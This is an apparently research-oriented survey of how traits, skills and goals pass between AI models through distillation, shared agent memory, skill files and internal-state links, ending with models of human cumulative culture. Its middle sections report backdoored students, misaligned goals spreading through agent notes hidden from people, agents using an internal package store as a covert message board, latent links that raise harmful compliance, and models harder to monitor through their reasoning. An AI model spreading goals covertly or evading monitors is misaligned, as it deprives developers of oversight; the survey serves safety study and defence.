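A filter that searches for suspicious content can't catch a trait that passes through innocent content. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) tested filters that estimate how much each example or token contributes to the trait. Removing divergence tokens worked best in most cases, but finding them requires comparison teachers with other traits, which a developer who doesn't know the trait can't easily create. Methods that don't need comparison teachers ranged from working well to barely working.

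Developers who know which trait they want to block can intervene during training. Liu and colleagues tracked the student's movement along the direction of the trait and penalised movement outside a permitted range. This cut misaligned answers from 29.55 to 6.45 per cent with little loss of accuracy on the main task. A general constraint that doesn't target a particular trait may be less effective. Kitkana and Arora tested "liminal training", which initially keeps the student's outputs close to those of its starting model, then gradually relaxes this constraint. Their student still reached 49 per cent accuracy on digits, compared with 55 per cent without the constraint.

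Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, developed a method for unknown traits. One teacher generates several datasets for different tasks, and the developer trains a separate copy of the base model on each. The resulting weight changes differ because the tasks require different skills, but the hidden trait should appear in all of them to about the same degree. For any direction v, the method compares the variance of the changes along v with the square of their mean,

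ρ(v) = Var(v)/mean(v)².

A small ρ means every dataset pushes the model in that direction about equally. The developer can exaggerate the most consistent direction until the model mentions the trait in unrelated conversations, and then subtract that direction. Egan and colleagues recovered animal preferences this way without being told which animal was preferred, and removed them with almost no effect on task performance.

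The method returns a direction whether or not there is a trait, so a person has to interpret the result. It would also miss a disposition that a task requires or that only some datasets convey. A backdoor would be a harder test than a preference for an animal. The students in *Beyond Owls* answered in French only when the prompt contained a female name, so exaggerating the right direction might not reveal the trigger.

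### Skills that a fresh student leaves behind

Distillation can also leave out something the teacher still has. Developers sometimes train a model to suppress a dangerous skill, which researchers call unlearning. The suppression is usually shallow, and a little further training on the forbidden material brings the skill back. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) examined whether the suppressed skill passes to a student.

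In one experiment, researchers trained a model with 100 million weights on 2 billion tokens, half in English and half in Korean, and treated Korean as the unwanted skill. They also trained an ideal comparison model on the English half alone. When they trained the bilingual model to reproduce the comparison model's probabilities, the two behaved almost identically, but the bilingual model relearned Korean much faster than the comparison model learned it. A student with random starting weights, trained on the same probabilities, learned Korean about as slowly as the comparison model. A second test, with multiplication and division as the unwanted skills, gave the same result.

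Normally no ideal comparison model exists, so Lee and colleagues next suppressed the unwanted skills with three standard unlearning methods and distilled each suppressed model into a fresh student. The students kept the wanted skills and resisted relearning the unwanted ones far better than their teachers did, in some cases nearly as well as a model trained only on filtered data. One method worked less well in arithmetic, where its suppressed teacher was still 6.8 per cent accurate on the unwanted problems and only 62 per cent accurate on the wanted ones.

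The skill failed to transfer because it no longer appeared in the teacher's outputs, and students with random weights had no other way to get it. Bandwidth was not the limit, since these students received full probabilities, the widest form of distillation.

A fresh student needs almost as much training as a new model, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the suppressed model's weights and repairing the damage by distillation. The damaged weights are

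(1 − α)θ + αβN,

where θ is the suppressed model, N is random noise, β sets the strength of the noise and α runs from 0 for no damage to 1 for a complete replacement. Larger values of α made relearning harder but the repair more expensive. At its strongest, the method was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data, with 60 to 80 per cent of the computing. Results were less clear for Gemma-2-2B, a published model with 2 billion weights. Relearning dangerous biology and computer security became harder, but general knowledge scores fell by 4.88 per cent on average, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they repaired this model with too little data.

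### What gets through and what doesn't

A narrow channel is most likely to block a skill and pass a disposition when teacher and student share a base model and the text is about something else. A random network's behaviour didn't pass through sampled tokens at all, while malice passed through lists of numbers. Size in bits doesn't explain the difference. At 16 bits per weight, the random network's 420 weights fit in 6,720 bits. Dubiński and colleagues scored 1,408 games to find the vector that made their teacher cheat at chess, and those scores supplied at most about 5,400 bits. But the base model could already cheat and sometimes did, so the student needed only a push in an existing direction. The random network's behaviour had no such direction, so the student had to build the skill from faint traces in the tokens.

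The useful distinction is therefore between what the base model can nearly do already and what is new to it. Letter counting is a skill, yet it passed through 11,000 ordinary answers because the student could already count a little. Some dispositions, such as a secret loyalty that depends on recognising many particular situations, could be as hard to pass on as the random network. The French backdoor is similar but simpler, and passing it on took either probabilities or millions of lists.

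The reverse happens when the student has a different base model and the text openly teaches the skill. DeepSeek's Qwen and Llama students learned reasoning from R1's solutions, but hidden preferences would have been harder to pass on this way. Cloud and colleagues' preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. When Dubiński and colleagues trained a Nemotron model on the Qwen letter-counting teacher's answers, its score stayed at 9.5 per cent, although direct training on the task raised it to 80.9. But a student that imitates solutions in which the teacher cheats can learn to cheat whatever its base model. Liu and colleagues found that hidden traits transferred much more weakly between different models, but sometimes still did. They also cite work in which traits passed between model families through filtered records of agents at work.

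A cap on the number of examples may also block a hidden disposition while still letting an openly taught skill through. Kajitsuka and colleagues' student models improved on most puzzles with about 150 worked solutions, whereas the experiments with number lists typically use 10,000 lists or more. But the cap would have to be very tight. DeepSeek's 800,000 examples were far more than a simple preference seems to need, so a limit loose enough to allow that kind of distillation gives little protection to a student that shares its teacher's base model.

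The most exposed developer is therefore one that trains a new model on the outputs of an older model with the same base, which can happen entirely within one company. Starting the new model from different weights would block most hidden traits and keep suppressed skills from carrying over, but the developer would have to repeat the training that the shared base made unnecessary.

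## What running agents pass to each other

Running agents can share what they learn without training. They can message each other, but the messages disappear when a session ends, so developers also give them a shared memory, a file or folder where they leave notes for later agents. Instruction files, often called skills, each describe how to do one kind of task, and the software around the model adds them to the prompt.

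### From a discovery to a standing instruction

*Gym-Anything* (2026) reports how one useful procedure spread between agents through a shared memory. The agents were setting up 200 software applications for other agents to practise using. At first, the memory held only people's instructions on the setup steps, the checks to run and the code to use. Then one agent, working on a web platform made up of several services, discovered that the screen couldn't open until the services were ready. It added to the memory that the setup had to keep checking until they were. Later agents included this check by default for every web platform, and their setups went faster.

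As the memory grew, agents began to miss important details in it, so another agent periodically read all the notes and condensed them into general lessons. The bottleneck was how much text an agent could read carefully, rather than how much the link could carry.

A larger memory helps only if it contains the entry the agent needs. *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (2026) gave new agents none, part or all of the memory an earlier agent had built while exploring a simulated world. Agents whose portion ended before a crucial discovery did no better than agents with no memory.

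### How much a skill file helps

*SkillRevise* (2026) measured how much one model's instructions help other models. GPT-5.5 produced skill files, and the researchers gave the final versions unchanged to four other models. They counted how many of 57 tasks each model completed without a skill, with GPT-5.5's skill, and with a skill revised for that model.

| Model | No skill | GPT-5.5's skill | Own revised skill |
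|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 16 | 33 | 41 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14 | 27 | 38 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 16 | 19 | 33 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 6 | 11 | 26 |

The borrowed file improved Opus 4.7's results about two thirds as much as its own file did, while Kimi 2.6 got less than a fifth of the improvement it got from its own. The test favoured GPT-5.5's files somewhat, since it included only tasks that GPT-5.5 had completed. Even so, the transfer takes very few bits. A skill file of 2,000 tokens holds at most 34,000 bits, or about 4 kilobytes. A cap tight enough to block such a file would also block most other useful messages between agents.

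The model that writes a skill doesn't have to be stronger than the one that uses it. In *WikiSkill* (2026), skills from two Qwen models with 4 and 27 billion weights raised Gemini 3.5 Flash's score on a mathematics test from 33.0 per cent to 67.5 and 73.9 per cent. Models can also pass on skills for physical tasks. *Explore, Execute, Evolve* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol controlled a robot successfully in 4 of 30 trials on its own and in 21 of 30 with skills from GPT-6 Astra.

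But borrowed skills often fail to help. *SkillGen* (2026) tried 120 combinations of writer, user and task. The borrowed skill raised the score by more than five percentage points in 42 per cent of them and lowered it in 30 per cent. A skill can also be too specific to its original setting. *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) found that instructions developed for one professional role lowered the scores of agents in another role by 4.8 to 7.5 points. Skills based on several models' experience scored 73.1 per cent, compared with 36.0 to 59.4 per cent for those based on one model's.

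Agents that share notes can also divide up the work of learning, much as Hinton's identical copies do by averaging their weights. In *Revolutionizing Long-Term Memory in AI* (2026), ten agents with a shared memory reached a success rate of 0.62 after 50 questions each, while a single agent needed 500 questions to reach the same rate. But all ten worked through the same 50 questions in different orders, so some of the gain may have come from looking up solutions that other agents had already found.

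Agents need the channel for some tasks. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra agents whose work depended on a partner's. With a shared store, both partners succeeded in 49 of 50 runs. When each agent had a private store instead, the agents kept writing notes, but none of the 50 pairs succeeded.

### The argument that dispositions could spread through memory

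Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* argues that long-lived memories could spread a disposition that training never selected. Suppose a model leaves training with mostly good values, but in a few unusual situations an instance (one running copy) adopts a long-term goal its developer wouldn't want. That instance has a reason to influence later ones, because they could continue its work, while an instance that cares only about its current task has little reason to. Notes that promote such long-term goals would therefore tend to accumulate in memory, and instances that read them might write more.

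In the post's example, an AI dislikes how its developer treats AI systems. It usually does nothing serious about this, but occasionally it leaves a note in a memory that people can't read, and the note makes later instances care more about the issue. Tests before release would probably miss the problem, because the goal would still be rare and testers could not recreate a memory built up over a long deployment.

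Commenters on the post questioned whether deployment would favour such goals any more than training does. One argued that training selects behaviour much more intensely than the copying of notes does, so if training hasn't produced a power-seeking model, copying notes is unlikely to either. The commenter also expected sloppy work and cheating on tests to spread first, because notes that bring quick results would go through more rounds of copying than notes that take six months to help. The same commenter doubted that text alone could turn a model with fixed weights into a consistent schemer, an AI that secretly works against its developer.

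The reply was that a training episode leaves almost nothing behind, whereas work done in deployment remains and later instances can continue or undo it, which makes long-term planning more natural in deployment. Another commenter pointed out that many deployments may run in parallel, so a goal that arises in only one could still spread to the rest. The objections seem strongest for memories kept as plain text, and the commenter who raised them was less confident about other kinds of memory.

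A later post, Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, calls this the most plausible near-term route to an AI that consistently works against its developers. As an example of a trait spreading during deployment, it cites a period when xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on X. It considers the full scenario quite unlikely with current models because they are still poor at stealth and long-term planning. Of the company risk reports it reviewed, only Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos explicitly discussed the danger.

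### Measurements of spread

Researchers have tested the later steps of the argument by giving an agent the unwanted goal. Das, Tay and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, used 20 scenarios and 11 models. A system prompt gave the first agent a misaligned goal that it couldn't yet act on. A second agent, with a neutral prompt and an unrelated task, then read the first one's memory. When the first agent's prompt stated the goal explicitly, the second agent carried it out in 58 per cent of runs. When the prompt described only what the first agent cared about, the second agent did so in 18 per cent. Because the researchers supplied the goal, these rates don't show how often agents develop one on their own.

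*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) followed ideas through chains of up to ten agents. Each agent exchanged messages with a new one, and then the software erased the conversation and left only the agents' files. The researchers had selected the starting messages over several rounds for their ability to spread, but the content often changed as it spread. One message started as a claim that AI agents depended on American technology and later became one about their dependence on Linux computers. Ideas changed less when agents copied them word for word.

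Agents were much more likely to pass on an idea if they stored it in the file that defines their identity and goals. In tests with messages that asked for a specific action, agents that wrote the message into that file passed it on in 55 per cent of encounters, compared with 17 per cent for agents that stored it elsewhere. If agents pass on an idea with probability p, the number of carriers grows when each carrier meets more than 1/p new agents, which is about two in the first case and six in the second.

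Harmful ideas spread less well than harmless ones, and some models resisted them completely. A short warning in an agent's instructions stopped nearly all the spread. The same methods of spreading ideas also failed on a simulated social network, and Papadopoulos and colleagues found no evidence of very successful spread on Moltbook, a real network for AI agents. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) found that a belief was harder to remove from a population of agents than to keep out.

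A developer can repeat alignment tests during deployment, have instances that can't access the memory check the work of those that can, and reset agents to their original state if something goes wrong. These measures cover only the channels the developer knows about. According to Das and colleagues, agents in separate test runs at OpenAI in July 2026 turned an internal store of software packages into a message board, where later agents read and built on earlier notes. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 472* that researchers found 18,000 posts on a German message board from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's.

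### Sending internal states

Agents can send each other hidden states instead of text. A hidden state is the list of numbers that a model computes for each token. A model also keeps numbers from every layer in a key-value cache, which it uses to write each new token. *Beyond tokens* (2026) gives the size of a token as about 15 bits and that of a hidden state as about 40,000 bits. The 40,000 bits are the space the numbers take up, and much of that space may hold nothing useful to the receiver.

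Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, connected pairs of different models in this way. Both models read the same question. A trained network then translates the sender's cache and adds the result to the receiver's, layer by layer:

new cache = Cₙ + Fₙ(Cₙ, S),

where Cₙ is the receiver's cache at layer n, S is the sender's cache at the matching layer and Fₙ is the translator. In the comparison method, the sender wrote an analysis of the question for the receiver to read. Depending on the sender, exchanging caches was 3.1 to 5.4 percentage points more accurate than exchanging text. Fu and colleagues put the average speedup at 2.5 times. In one test, text took 1.6 seconds per question, mostly because the sender had to write 80 tokens, while the cache method took 0.45 seconds.

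Most of the improvement didn't depend on knowledge from another model, as their control experiments show. These are average accuracies over four sets of questions for a receiver with 0.6 billion weights, with a different model of 0.5 billion weights as its partner:

| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Receiver alone | 37.0 |
| Receiver after ordinary training, no partner | 41.5 |
| Text from the partner | 42.6 |
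| Cache from a copy of the receiver | 46.4 |
| Cache from the partner | 48.0 |

The receiver gained 9.5 of the 11 points when it exchanged caches with a copy of itself, which contains no information the receiver lacks. Much of that gain probably came from the extra training and computing, so the partner's different knowledge may have contributed only about 1.5 points.

*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) needed no translator because all its agents ran the same model. In one arrangement, a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver work in turn. Instead of writing text, each agent feeds its hidden states back into itself for a few dozen steps, then passes its whole cache to the next. Only the last agent writes text. Across nine tests, this team was on average 14.6 per cent more accurate than a single model, but only 2.8 per cent more accurate than the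 same team using text. A second arrangement, in which specialists report to a summariser, was 4.6 per cent more accurate than its text version. Both teams ran at least four times as fast as their text versions.

Zou and colleagues calculate that one hidden state could in theory carry as much information as 236 to 471 tokens, depending on the model. The measured gain in accuracy was tiny by comparison. Teams of agents restricted to text scored a few points lower and ran at about a quarter of the speed. The tests used short tasks and fairly small models, so the losses might be greater on long projects.

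Text also works for almost any pair of models and any subject, which is not yet true of internal states. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) had to train its links for particular tasks and found no detectable benefit when it reused those links on new tasks.

Such links can change dispositions too. In *Safety of Latent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems*, Huzaifa, Mavali and Eisenhofer (2026) replaced text between agents with links trained only on harmless examples, leaving the models unchanged. The teams became faster but complied with harmful requests more often. On a scale from 0 to 100, compliance rose from 4.4 to 31.1 in a team of two, from 3.2 to 31.7 in a chain of three, and from 12.5 to 20.8 when two experts reported to a third agent. This may be because the training rewarded completing tasks but not preserving refusals.

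### How far people can rely on readable text

The strongest argument for keeping agents on a slower, narrower channel is that people can inspect it. Most of the evidence about inspection comes from reasoning traces, which agents write for themselves rather than for each other. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that checking a model's reasoning can catch misbehaviour far better than watching only its actions and outputs. Researchers from several leading AI companies and institutes called the opportunity to monitor reasoning "fragile" in the title of a joint paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025).

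By October 2026, it had become harder to monitor some models through their written reasoning. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra shows "a substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information when the model misbehaves, according to the OpenAI report quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, and the model can do many more tasks without written reasoning. Google DeepMind also found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its predecessors, though its reasoning was still legible and informative. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models.

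Davies and Bearman set out five conditions for useful monitoring. The model must need written reasoning for difficult tasks, and people must be able to understand that reasoning. The reasoning must match what the model computes, and the monitor must recognise harmful behaviour in it. Reading it must also reveal more than watching the model's actions. Requiring agents to write in plain language helps mainly with the second condition.

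Messages between agents may remain informative for longer than private reasoning. An agent can work something out without writing it down, but a partner that receives only text can't use what the text leaves out. Readers can still miss part of what a message carries. *Thought Virus* (Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues, 2026) studies misalignment that spreads between agents through subliminal prompting, a relative of the subliminal learning that occurs in training. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) found that a summary of a hostile conversation could look harmless to standard detectors and still influence what an agent wrote later.

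## Models of cumulative culture under lossy copying

People can't copy the connections in each other's brains, so human societies pass on everything they know through talk, demonstration and practice. Even so, knowledge has built up over generations to a level nobody could reach alone. Researchers call this cumulative culture and have built mathematical models to find out how much copying error it can survive. The models deal with how accurately knowledge is copied, not how many bits per second are transferred. Their results also depend on how many people learn from one another and who learns from whom.

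### Copying the most skilled person

Rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century, Tasmanians used only about 24 kinds of tool, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more. Tasmanians had once made some of the missing tools. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, one for every 15 from 4,000 years ago, and none from the last 3,500 years or so. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed that the islanders lost such skills because too few people were left to learn from each other.

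Each person in Henrich's model has a level of skill, z, which could be how straight an arrow they can make. In every generation, N learners try to copy the most skilled member of the previous generation. Their results vary, and most are worse than the original. Henrich describes the results with a Gumbel distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a longer tail on the high side. The curve peaks at α below the skill of the person being copied, and β measures how widely the results spread.

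Two facts about this curve are enough to work out how average skill changes. Its mean lies 0.577β above its peak, and the highest of N results lies, on average, β ln N above the mean, where ln is the natural logarithm. The person everyone copies is therefore β ln N better than the average of their own generation. The learners then fall short of that person by α − 0.577β on average. Subtracting this loss from the gain gives the change in average skill per generation:

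Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N).

Copying errors thus have two opposite effects. The usual shortfall, α, lowers average skill. The spread, β, raises it, because now and then a lucky mistake or a successful experiment makes a learner better than the person they copied, and the whole next generation copies that learner. A larger population produces more such accidents. Skill declines if the population is smaller than

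N\* = exp(α/β − 0.577),

which is the value of N that makes Δz zero. The same distribution gives the chance that any one learner surpasses the person they copied, which is 1 − exp(−e^(−α/β)).

| α/β | Chance of surpassing the person copied | N\* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | below 1 |
| 2 | 13% | 4 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 83 |
| 8 | 0.03% | 1,670 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 12,400 |

In this model, a larger population compensates poorly for inaccurate copying. Each time α/β rises by 1, the population must be 2.7 times as large to maintain its skill. At the threshold population size, there is only a 43 per cent chance that anyone in a generation surpasses the previous best, but occasional large gains offset the more frequent losses.

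If α were 0, the most common result would equal the original, and the long upper tail would make the average higher than the original. Skill would then rise in a population of any size, even with a single learner per generation. Perfect copying, as when a computer duplicates a weights file, also requires β to be 0. Average skill would then rise once to that of the best person and stay there. If α and β both fall by half, the threshold stays the same but skill changes half as fast. In a simulation in *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026), groups that adopted an AI tool that halved both α and β did better at first than groups whose tool cut α by a fifth and β by a twentieth, but fell behind after 18 generations.

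The model also explains how a society could lose some skills while improving others. Suppose the number of learners falls from 4,000 to 1,000. A skill with α/β = 8 goes from gaining 0.9β per generation to losing 0.5β. An easier skill, with α/β = 6, still improves, but its gain falls from 2.9β to 1.5β. In Tasmania, stone tools became somewhat finer while bone tools disappeared. Henrich estimated that the island had 800 to 1,000 effective learners, based on a population of about 4,000. Individual Tasmanians may well have reinvented lost techniques, but in a population that small the next generations would have lost them again.

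Henrich had no measurements of α or β for any real tool, so the match is only qualitative. Some of the archaeology is also in doubt. Tasmanians seem to have stopped eating fish about 3,800 years ago, but one archaeologist has argued that the older fish bones came from the stomachs of seals.

### Why one teacher is not enough

Many traits are all-or-nothing, such as knowing how to crack a particular nut. *One cultural parent makes no culture* (Enquist, Strimling and colleagues, 2010) models how such a trait survives. A "cultural parent" is anyone a learner tries to copy, related or not. Suppose a fraction x of the population has the trait, and a parent who has it passes it on with probability p. If each learner has one randomly chosen parent, the fraction in the next generation is px, which is smaller than x unless copying never fails. Even with p = 0.9, a trait that everybody has at the start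 is held by less than 10 per cent of the population after 22 generations.

Repeating the lesson slows the decline but doesn't stop it. With p = 0.4, a learner who makes three attempts to learn from a parent with the trait acquires it 78 per cent of the time. After ten generations, only 9 per cent of the population still has the trait, because a learner whose parent lacks it can't acquire it however often they try.

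Learning from several different people changes the result. Any one parent both has the trait and passes it on with probability px, so all n parents fail with probability (1 − px)ⁿ. The fraction in the next generation is therefore

x′ = 1 − (1 − px)ⁿ.

When the trait is rare, this is close to npx, so each generation has about np times as many carriers as the last. The trait can spread only if np is greater than 1. As it becomes common, many learners receive it from more than one parent, and the extra copies don't create more carriers. The fraction then settles where x′ = x.

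With a fidelity of p = 0.4 and two parents, np is 0.8. A trait that everyone has falls to 64 per cent of the population in one generation, then to 45, then 33, and eventually to zero. With three parents, np is 1.2 and the equation x = 1 − (1 − 0.4x)³ has the solution 0.44, so the trait persists in 44 per cent of the population. With four parents, the share is 77 per cent. With ten parents, a fidelity of only 0.23 is enough to keep the trait in 90 per cent of the population.

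These figures assume a very large population. In a small one, chance eventually eliminates any trait, even when np is above 1. But Enquist and colleagues found that the expected time until a trait is lost grows so steeply with p that a small improvement in copying can make a short-lived trait practically permanent.

A useful trait learned from one parent might still survive if its carriers live longer and so teach more people. At p = 0.9, the trait would have to lengthen their lives by more than 11 per cent to survive, and by 111 per cent to remain in 90 per cent of the population. People might also rediscover the trait on their own, but to keep it at 90 per cent with p = 0.9, almost half of those who failed to learn it from a parent would have to do so. A trait that easy to rediscover hardly needs teaching, so rediscovery can't preserve the difficult knowledge that cumulative culture depends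 on.

The reliability of real copying is often below 0.9. Birdsong, one of the most accurate traditions among animals, has an error rate of 15 to 25 per cent per generation, even though young birds hear several adults many times. Enquist and colleagues accept that a long human apprenticeship may come close to perfect copying. They point out that even when a craft passes mainly from parent to child, other people usually teach it too. Among the Maya, for instance, 64 per cent of sons learned to hunt from their fathers and the rest from other people.

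### Keeping traits long enough to build on them

A trait that survives does not necessarily improve. *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture* (Lewis and Laland, 2012) simulates a population's whole stock of traits to find out when simple traits develop into complex ones. The population starts with two of ten basic traits. At each of 5,000 steps, it invents another basic trait, combines two traits, modifies one, or loses one. Each trait has a usefulness score, and the population tends to lose less useful traits first. Lewis and Laland used a lower rate of loss to represent higher fidelity, since Enquist and colleagues had shown that accurate copying makes traits last longer.

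Complex culture developed only when losses made up at most half of all steps, and there was a large jump when the share fell from 50 to 40 per cent. The loss rate alone explained 75 per cent of the variation in an overall measure of the number, complexity and usefulness of a population's traits. The rate of combination explained 30 per cent and the rate of modification 10 per cent. Inventing basic traits more often made no significant difference.

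The threshold at one half is partly a result of the simulation's design. Every step adds or removes a trait, so the stock of traits can keep growing only if gains outnumber losses. Raising the loss rate also automatically lowers the combined rate of the three creative processes, so Lewis and Laland ran a second set of simulations that varied each rate separately. The four strongest effects were the loss rate and interactions that included it, so the importance of fidelity doesn't depend on the first design. The ranking of the other processes is less certain, because modification mattered more than combination in the second set.

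Low losses also do not guarantee rapid growth. When losses occurred at 40 per cent of steps, a population that relied heavily on new inventions levelled off at fewer than 100 traits, because there were only ten basic traits to find. Another population had the same loss rate but combined and modified traits more often. It reached several hundred traits, and its growth was still accelerating. High fidelity can preserve bad ideas too. When populations modified traits often and rarely lost any, many inferior versions stayed in use.

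Other work broadly supports a threshold, but its position depends on the model. In the simulations of *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (2018), populations whose members already learned from each other reached cumulative culture under a wide range of conditions once fidelity exceeded 0.85. Populations that began with mostly independent learners needed nearly perfect copying. The simulations were designed to make social learning hard to establish, so these figures may be too high.

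Laboratory experiments are consistent at least in direction, with less improvement accumulating when less information is passed on. In *The foundations of the human cultural niche* (2015), players built virtual objects by combining resources. Players who could see exactly which resources others had used reproduced the objects easily, while those who received only part of the recipe had to infer the rest. This difference strongly affected how much the groups accumulated. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* (2024) reviews experiments in which successive participants made paper aeroplanes, baskets and similar objects, and reports that improvement over the generations was more likely when participants could teach or talk to each other.

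### When there is more and more to learn

In Henrich's formula, α is fixed, so a population above the threshold improves by the same amount in every generation for ever. But advanced knowledge takes longer to learn and offers more opportunities for error. Mesoudi (2011), in *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, therefore made the shortfall grow with the skill that people had already accumulated. If the shortfall is αz instead of α, the change per generation becomes

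Δz = −αz + β(0.577 + ln N).

Skill stops rising when the two terms cancel, at

z = β(0.577 + ln N)/α.

With Mesoudi's values of α = 0.2, β = 0.05 and N = 100, skill increases by 0.06 per generation without limit in the original model but levels off at about 1.3 in the modified model. Increasing the population to 1,000 raises this ceiling by 44 per cent, while halving α doubles it. A population losing skill also eventually stops declining, because simpler knowledge is easier to pass on.

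In Mesoudi's second model, each person has a fixed amount of effort to use over a lifetime. They first copy what the previous generation knew, one trait after another, and then use any remaining effort to search for the next trait. If a person has 1,000 units of effort and copying each trait takes 5, nobody can learn more than 200 traits. As a population approaches that limit, its members use all their effort on copying and have none left for discovery. The limit is inversely proportional to the effort needed to copy each trait, so halving that effort would raise the limit to about 400.

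In this model, adding people helped only up to a point. Each step had 100 possible solutions, about half of them useless and a few much better than the rest. When learners could choose the best solution at every step from anyone in the previous generation, populations beyond about 100 gained almost nothing, because someone had usually found the best one already. When learners copied everything from the most successful person, larger populations helped up to about 1,000 people, but the final level was lower because learners also copied that person's inferior solutions and later knowledge built on them. When learners copied someone at random, population size had no effect.

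Some evidence suggests that learning costs do rise. Mesoudi cites a study by the economist Benjamin Jones, which found that the age at which scientists and inventors were most likely to make a major contribution rose from about 32 in 1900 to about 38 in 2000, mainly because they trained for longer. British students can reach a master's degree in mathematics without learning anything discovered after about 1900. But knowledge can also make learning easier, as better notation and printing have done. When Mesoudi let learning costs fall as knowledge grew, progress began slowly and then accelerated until costs reached the minimum he had set. The ceiling therefore depends on particular assumptions. *Cultural evolution by capital accumulation* (2020) notes that many earlier models assume people learn faster the more there is left for them to learn, and that Mesoudi's limit appears when this assumption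 is dropped.

### The dispute over population size

In 2016 the philosopher Krist Vaesen and colleagues challenged the use of such models to explain the archaeological record. Henrich's threshold depends on learners finding and copying the most skilled person. Vaesen and colleagues argued that there was little evidence of this in traditional societies, where children may learn mainly from their parents or follow the majority. In their simulations, population size had no effect on complexity if people learned only in those ways. They also objected to how Henrich defined complexity, and cited several studies that found no significant relationship between a society's population size and the complexity of its tools.

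Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, replied that the original paper had already dealt with parents. If a fraction q of learners copy the most skilled person and the others copy a parent, Henrich's formula becomes

Δz = q[−α + β(0.577 + ln N)].

A smaller q slows change but does not affect the threshold. Population size becomes irrelevant only if q is exactly zero, which Henrich and colleagues consider unrealistic. They cite evidence that children first learn from their parents and later switch to someone better if they find one. Aka foragers in central Africa, for example, learn from great hunters and respected shamans.

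This reply is weaker than it looks, because the formula assumes that children match their parents' skill on average. If copying a parent is as error-prone as copying an expert, every learner suffers the loss but only a fraction q gets the benefit of an outstanding example. The change per generation is then −α + β(0.577 + q ln N), and the threshold becomes

N\* = exp((α/β − 0.577)/q).

When α/β = 5, the critical population rises from 83 to about 6,900 if half the learners copy their parents. Vaesen and colleagues were therefore right that how people choose whom to copy matters a great deal, even if people rarely learn only from their parents.

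Henrich and colleagues answered that the studies that found no correlation had counted the wrong people. N is the number of people who share information, including those in neighbouring groups. A band of 50 that regularly meets other bands may belong to a learning population of thousands, so a census of the band is a poor measure of N. The distinction is sound, but it makes the theory hard to test. Unless researchers can measure contact between groups independently, they can attribute almost any result to the size of an unobserved network. Experiments avoid this problem because the researchers control who sees what, and Henrich and colleagues cite several in which larger groups accumulated more skill. Those experiments support the mechanism, but they can't establish that it caused the losses in Tasmania, a question Henrich and colleagues left for a separate paper.

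### Why partial connection can help

In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, Derex and Boyd (2016) tested whether a group does best when everyone can see everyone else's work. They had 24 groups of six students, and each student had 72 attempts to create a remedy for a virus by combining three ingredients from a set of six. All 56 possible combinations earned a score, and two also revealed a new ingredient, A1 or B1. Combinations with A1 could lead to A2 and then A3, while those with B1 could lead to B2 and then B3. To progress beyond the third level, a group had to complete both paths and combine A3 with B3.

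In half of the groups, every student saw the remedies of all five others after each attempt. Each of the other groups was split into three pairs. In these groups, each student saw only their partner's remedies, but from the 36th attempt on, students occasionally visited another pair.

| Discovery | Fully connected groups (of 12) | Partly connected groups (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| A3 | 6 | 11 |
| B3 | 4 | 8 |
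| Both A3 and B3 | 0 | 7 |

All seven groups that found both then combined them. The fully connected groups had higher scores early on, but on average they reached their best remedy after only 35 attempts and then made no further progress. Students adopted a useful new ingredient within two attempts in almost 70 per cent of cases. Once someone had found A1, for example, the whole group followed that path, and going back to explore the other would have meant accepting lower scores for a while. The pairs had less to copy, so they were more likely to take different paths, and the later visits brought their discoveries together. Restricting exchange slowed the groups at first but led to discoveries that the fully connected groups never made.

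Whether partial isolation helps depends on the kind of problem. It is useful when discoveries build on each other and the best results require combining separate lines of work. In an earlier experiment by Mason and Watts, which Derex and Boyd discuss, better-connected groups did better. Participants searched a map for the most valuable spot and could jump to any position at any time, so an early choice never closed off the alternatives.

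Students in the virus game could easily copy a remedy exactly once they saw it, so the pairs ran little risk of losing what they knew. If copying were lossy, the thresholds of Henrich and of Enquist and colleagues would apply to small isolated groups, which might lose their discoveries before anyone could combine them. Derex and Boyd therefore expect an intermediate degree of connection to work best outside the laboratory. In a later model, from *Divide and conquer* (Derex, Perreault and Boyd, 2018), accumulation was also greatest at intermediate levels of fragmentation. *Cultural selection shapes network structure* (2019) describes a related trade-off. In its simulations, people became much more proficient once they had about five connections each, but the population kept fewer different traits.

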